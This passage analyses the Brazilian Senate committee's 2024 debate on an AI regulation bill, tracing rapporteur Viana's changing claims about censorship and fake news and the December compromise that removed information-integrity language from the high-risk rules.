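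Viana could have said accurately that the report created no crime of spreading false news. His phrase "far from" was too strong because the text included a principle about the quality of information, and opponents could easily rebut him by quoting it.

He was just as firm about wanting a vote before the July recess, ahead of the committee's scheduled end in August. He said that people who had already taken part in the hearings had submitted 40 amendments, and asked what could justify another 40 or 50. He said requests that served only to "postpone, postpone, postpone" (*adiar, adiar, adiar*) would be a disservice to the country. Even so, the committee approved five more hearings that afternoon at the request of Marcos Pontes, who argued that the public had discussed Pacheco's original bill but not Gomes's very different text.

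### The circus ring

Three weeks later, on 9 July, Viana told the committee that "there is no hurry to vote" (*não há pressa em votar*). He said he and Gomes had agreed on this from the beginning. According to Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he announced that the committee would not vote that day, and would vote only after senators had cleared up the disputed points one by one.

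He then criticized the people who were calling the bill censorship. He said some members of Congress wanted the argument and the media attention in order to make money and take advantage of the population's *desinformação*, and that social media was full of people doing this. *Desinformação* can mean either disinformation or a lack of information. Viana seems to have meant mostly the second, since he later spoke of critics using "what people do not know" (*aquilo que as pessoas não sabem*). He said the Senate was no place for that kind of stage or *picadeiro* (circus ring). He also told the deputies to do their part, which suggests that some of the people he was criticizing sat in the lower house.

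Marcos Rogério thanked Viana for postponing the vote but objected to the word *picadeiro*. He said he would not have used it in such a setting and that it was especially inappropriate for people who were examining the bill responsibly. He also said he had gone through the bill article by article and found that AI was the smaller part of it, and that much of the rest concerned social networks and disinformation.

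Viana stood by the word "populist". He said he was glad Marcos Rogério had mentioned it, and drew on a distinction he had studied as a journalist, teacher and university researcher. A "popular" subject interests everyone, he said, while a "populist" one exploits people's fear, feelings and lack of information. He said many of those attacking the bill were populists who wanted to keep their likes up and even earn money.

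The distinction may describe some of the campaign against the bill well, but it does not answer the charge of censorship. Someone who earns money by warning about censorship can still be right about a particular clause. Viana named no critic and quoted no false post, so his colleagues could not check his accusation. Marcos Rogério had just described his own reading of the bill, so a reply to him needed to address its text.

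Viana gave Izalci Lucas a better answer. Lucas complained that the debate had drifted to fake news, which he said had nothing to do with AI in industry, and Viana fully agreed. If 1% or 2% of the text was in doubt, he said, "let's take it out" (*vamos tirar*), but senators should not put the other 98% at risk. This was a real offer, and Gomes did something very similar in December. But the doubtful part mattered a great deal to other senators. Rogério Carvalho, of the governing Workers' Party, told the same meeting that integrity was the most important subject in the report. Without it, he argued, AI would distort everything that people later built on its answers, including scientific articles.

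### Why the vote had to wait

Viana's claim that there had never been any hurry does not fit what he said on 18 June. The committee then held the extra hearings, and on 4 July Gomes read out a revised text and Viana gave senators more time. By 9 July Viana could say he had kept his side of the bargain with Pontes, and he could have used this to demand a vote.

He justified waiting by saying that a very controversial bill would not pass the full Senate or the Chamber. Gomes added that if the committee approved the text that week, it would sit idle during the recess and might then go to a Chamber that had not agreed to deal with it. About ten other Senate measures were already stuck there, he said. He also said that first the opposition and later the government had had enough votes to rush a text through, but that rushing it was not the aim.

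This is a good reason for a delay, and Viana should have admitted that it had changed his mind. It is unclear whether he also feared losing the vote that morning, since neither he nor Gomes said so. He remained interested in the bill and closed the meeting by saying that the committee would not give up on voting on it.

His prediction was half right. The compromise that followed got the bill through the Senate with little opposition, but it did not lead to a vote in the Chamber.

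The committee took up the vote again on 28 November. Viana said he had been on leave and absent for almost five months, and Gomes welcomed him back. His tone had changed. According to Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he said the early attacks on the committee were part of the discussion, and "that is democracy" (*isso é da democracia*). He praised Gomes for seeking consensus and avoiding radical positions, and spent most of his speech on attracting data centres.

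He also left the deadline for amendments open until 2 December and set the vote for the following day. Senators filed 49 more amendments in those few days, a quarter of the total.

### The December compromise

On 3 December Gomes submitted another revision, and the committee put off the vote for 48 hours. The text he presented on 5 December took most of the disputed language about information out of the operative rules. Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) gives his explanation of each change:

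- He took internet platforms' systems off the high-risk list because he considered the earlier wording too generic and thought its imprecision could harm free expression.
- Regulators could no longer cite a risk to information integrity when adding new uses to that list. Gomes also deleted three related grounds: risks to free expression, to the democratic process and to political pluralism.
- He cut an article that connected generative AI with information integrity, free expression and access to information.
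- He added an article, proposed by Marcos Rogério, to prevent anyone from interpreting the law in a way that restricts free expression.

Gomes refused one related opposition amendment, which would have cut the end of an article on reporting serious incidents. He kept that passage because it was only about such reports.

The high-risk list mattered so much because it could lead to some speakers losing much of their audience even if nobody ordered a platform to delete anything. Suppose a video platform has to assess how its recommendation system affects information integrity, and a regulator can fine it if the assessment is poor. The company may decide that it is safest to show disputed political videos to fewer people. This is a more serious worry than officials deleting posts, and Viana's assurances in June and July did not address it.

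Marcos Rogério's main question was who would have the power to say what information is reliable. He read out the wording he had fought, on the reliability, precision and consistency of information. He accepted that these were proper technical concerns, but thought that when applied to content they left room for every kind of interpretation and control. He said the government had already created a sort of "ministry of truth" (*ministério da verdade*), a body with the power to decide what counts as disinformation, and he did not want the bill to reinforce it.

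Humberto Costa, of the Workers' Party, called the disagreement artificial. He said the bill was about companies that gather information and make a product from it, not about people who spread fake news. He argued that someone who asks an AI system for an article, and perhaps pays for it, should be able to rely on what it contains.

The two senators were partly talking about different things. If a chatbot invents a court ruling, checking the register exposes the mistake without any need for a ministry of truth. A duty to test for such errors would give Costa much of what he wanted. But the wording Marcos Rogério read out covered information in general. A rule about "precision" gives a regulator far more discretion when a chatbot summarises a dispute about crime or vaccines. Costa's argument therefore supports a narrower rule than the one he was defending.

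Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, wanted to use the concept of information integrity against deepfakes. He praised the report for including it as a principle and announced that his side would challenge two of the accepted amendments on the Senate floor, including the one behind the new free-expression article. Marcos Rogério, describing the same text, told the committee that the wording he disliked was gone. Gomes's list of changes includes the criterion for new high-risk uses and the article on generative AI, but not the deletion of the general principle. The principle most likely survived but lost the rules that would have given it much effect.

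### "Perhaps not everyone's best report"

Viana opened the 5 December meeting by saying that no law is valid unless society's representatives agree on it and it works in practice. He had spoken to the senators one by one, including Izalci. He said the report might not be everyone's idea of the best one, but it was the one they had managed to reach "by consensus" (*consensualmente*). He said it met very old demands from artists and other copyright holders, and from journalists and creative companies. He also thanked Pacheco for working personally towards an agreement.

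He had once promised that the bill would be a model for the world, so this was a modest way to present it, and a mostly fair one. Senators from the government and the opposition praised the report, and Marcos Rogério thanked Viana for being firm but not inflexible in moving the bill forward. The committee approved it by a symbolic vote, in which members who agree stay as they are and there is no roll call.

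But the senators agreed more on advancing the bill than on its contents. Randolfe wanted to undo changes that Marcos Rogério had won, and Marcos Rogério said he still thought copyright belonged in a separate law. Rodrigo Cunha, from Viana's party, regretted that Gomes had rejected most of his amendments. All of them expected to continue the argument on the floor.

### The closing declaration

Just before the vote, Viana made a declaration in the name of all the senators who had taken part. It began "*Só não defende a integridade da informação quem manipula notícias falsas*" (only those who manipulate false news fail to defend information integrity). He added, again in their name, that through this bill Brazilian society would stop the irresponsible misuse of information in the digital environment and firmly defend the rights of those who turn the hardships of life into art.

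Taken literally, the declaration accused Marcos Rogério of manipulating false news. A few minutes earlier, Marcos Rogério had explained that he had worked hard to get information integrity out of the text, and Viana had congratulated him on his speech and called his contribution very important. Viana probably did not mean to accuse him and more likely had in mind the social media critics he had attacked in July. But in July he had said "many" critics were populists, while the word "only" in this declaration ruled out any honest objection. The transcript shows no protest from Marcos Rogério or anyone else before the vote.

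The declaration also doesn't match the bill well. Gomes had just told the committee that he was removing information integrity from the rules on high-risk systems and generative AI, a compromise that made the bill less likely to stop the misuse of information online. If information integrity survived as a general principle, Viana had some basis for linking the bill to the idea, but little for promising that the bill would stop such misuse.

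In June he had told the same committee that the report stayed far from fake news and that anyone who raised the subject was contaminating the debate. In December he presented tackling fake news as the text's main achievement, although the text by then had less to do with the subject. He did not explain the change.

The audience may be part of the explanation. Several artists were in the room, and Randolfe had read out a long list of the report's famous supporters, including the musicians Caetano Veloso, Gilberto Gil and Chico Buarque and the actress Fernanda Torres. They supported it because of copyright, which Viana addressed in the second half of his declaration. A line against false news was also likely to please them, but it was a poor summary of a compromise that had depended on Marcos Rogério.

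### After the committee's vote

The committee also approved two requests to treat the bill as urgent, and the bill reached the full Senate the same day. Plínio Valério protested there that 51 senators were too few to decide something that would affect millions of people. Damares Alves, a conservative, said she knew many people were worried about free expression, but she wanted a quick answer for the sake of children. The vote took place five days later.

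On 10 December, before that vote, Teresa Leitão of the Workers' Party argued for stronger rules. According to Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024), she blamed false news and extremist accounts for helping to organise the attack of 8 January 2023, when rioters stormed the seats of government in Brasília. She supported the bill but doubted that its controls would be enough to prevent a similar attack, and was much less confident about this than Viana had been. She also asked for public participation in overseeing AI and information integrity.

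In his farewell speech to the Science and Technology Committee on 11 December, Viana called the bill modern, open and, "in my view, sufficient" (*a meu ver, suficiente*) to regulate AI and contain any excesses and incidents, according to Senado Federal's *27ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática* (2024). He was proud of its rigorous care for fundamental rights, its attention to copyright and its means of containing excessive risks. He said the AI committee had argued "to the limits of exhaustion" (*até os limites da exaustão*) and had reached "some" points of consensus, a weaker claim than he had made six days earlier. He did not repeat the promise about false information. He referred to the bill as "the new legislation" (*a nova legislação*), though Gomes had reminded senators on 5 December that their vote was only a first step.

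Damares then praised him for guaranteeing free expression. She said that some proposals had put it at risk, and that he had met the various demands while protecting every constitutional freedom. She did not name the proposals. Viana thanked her.
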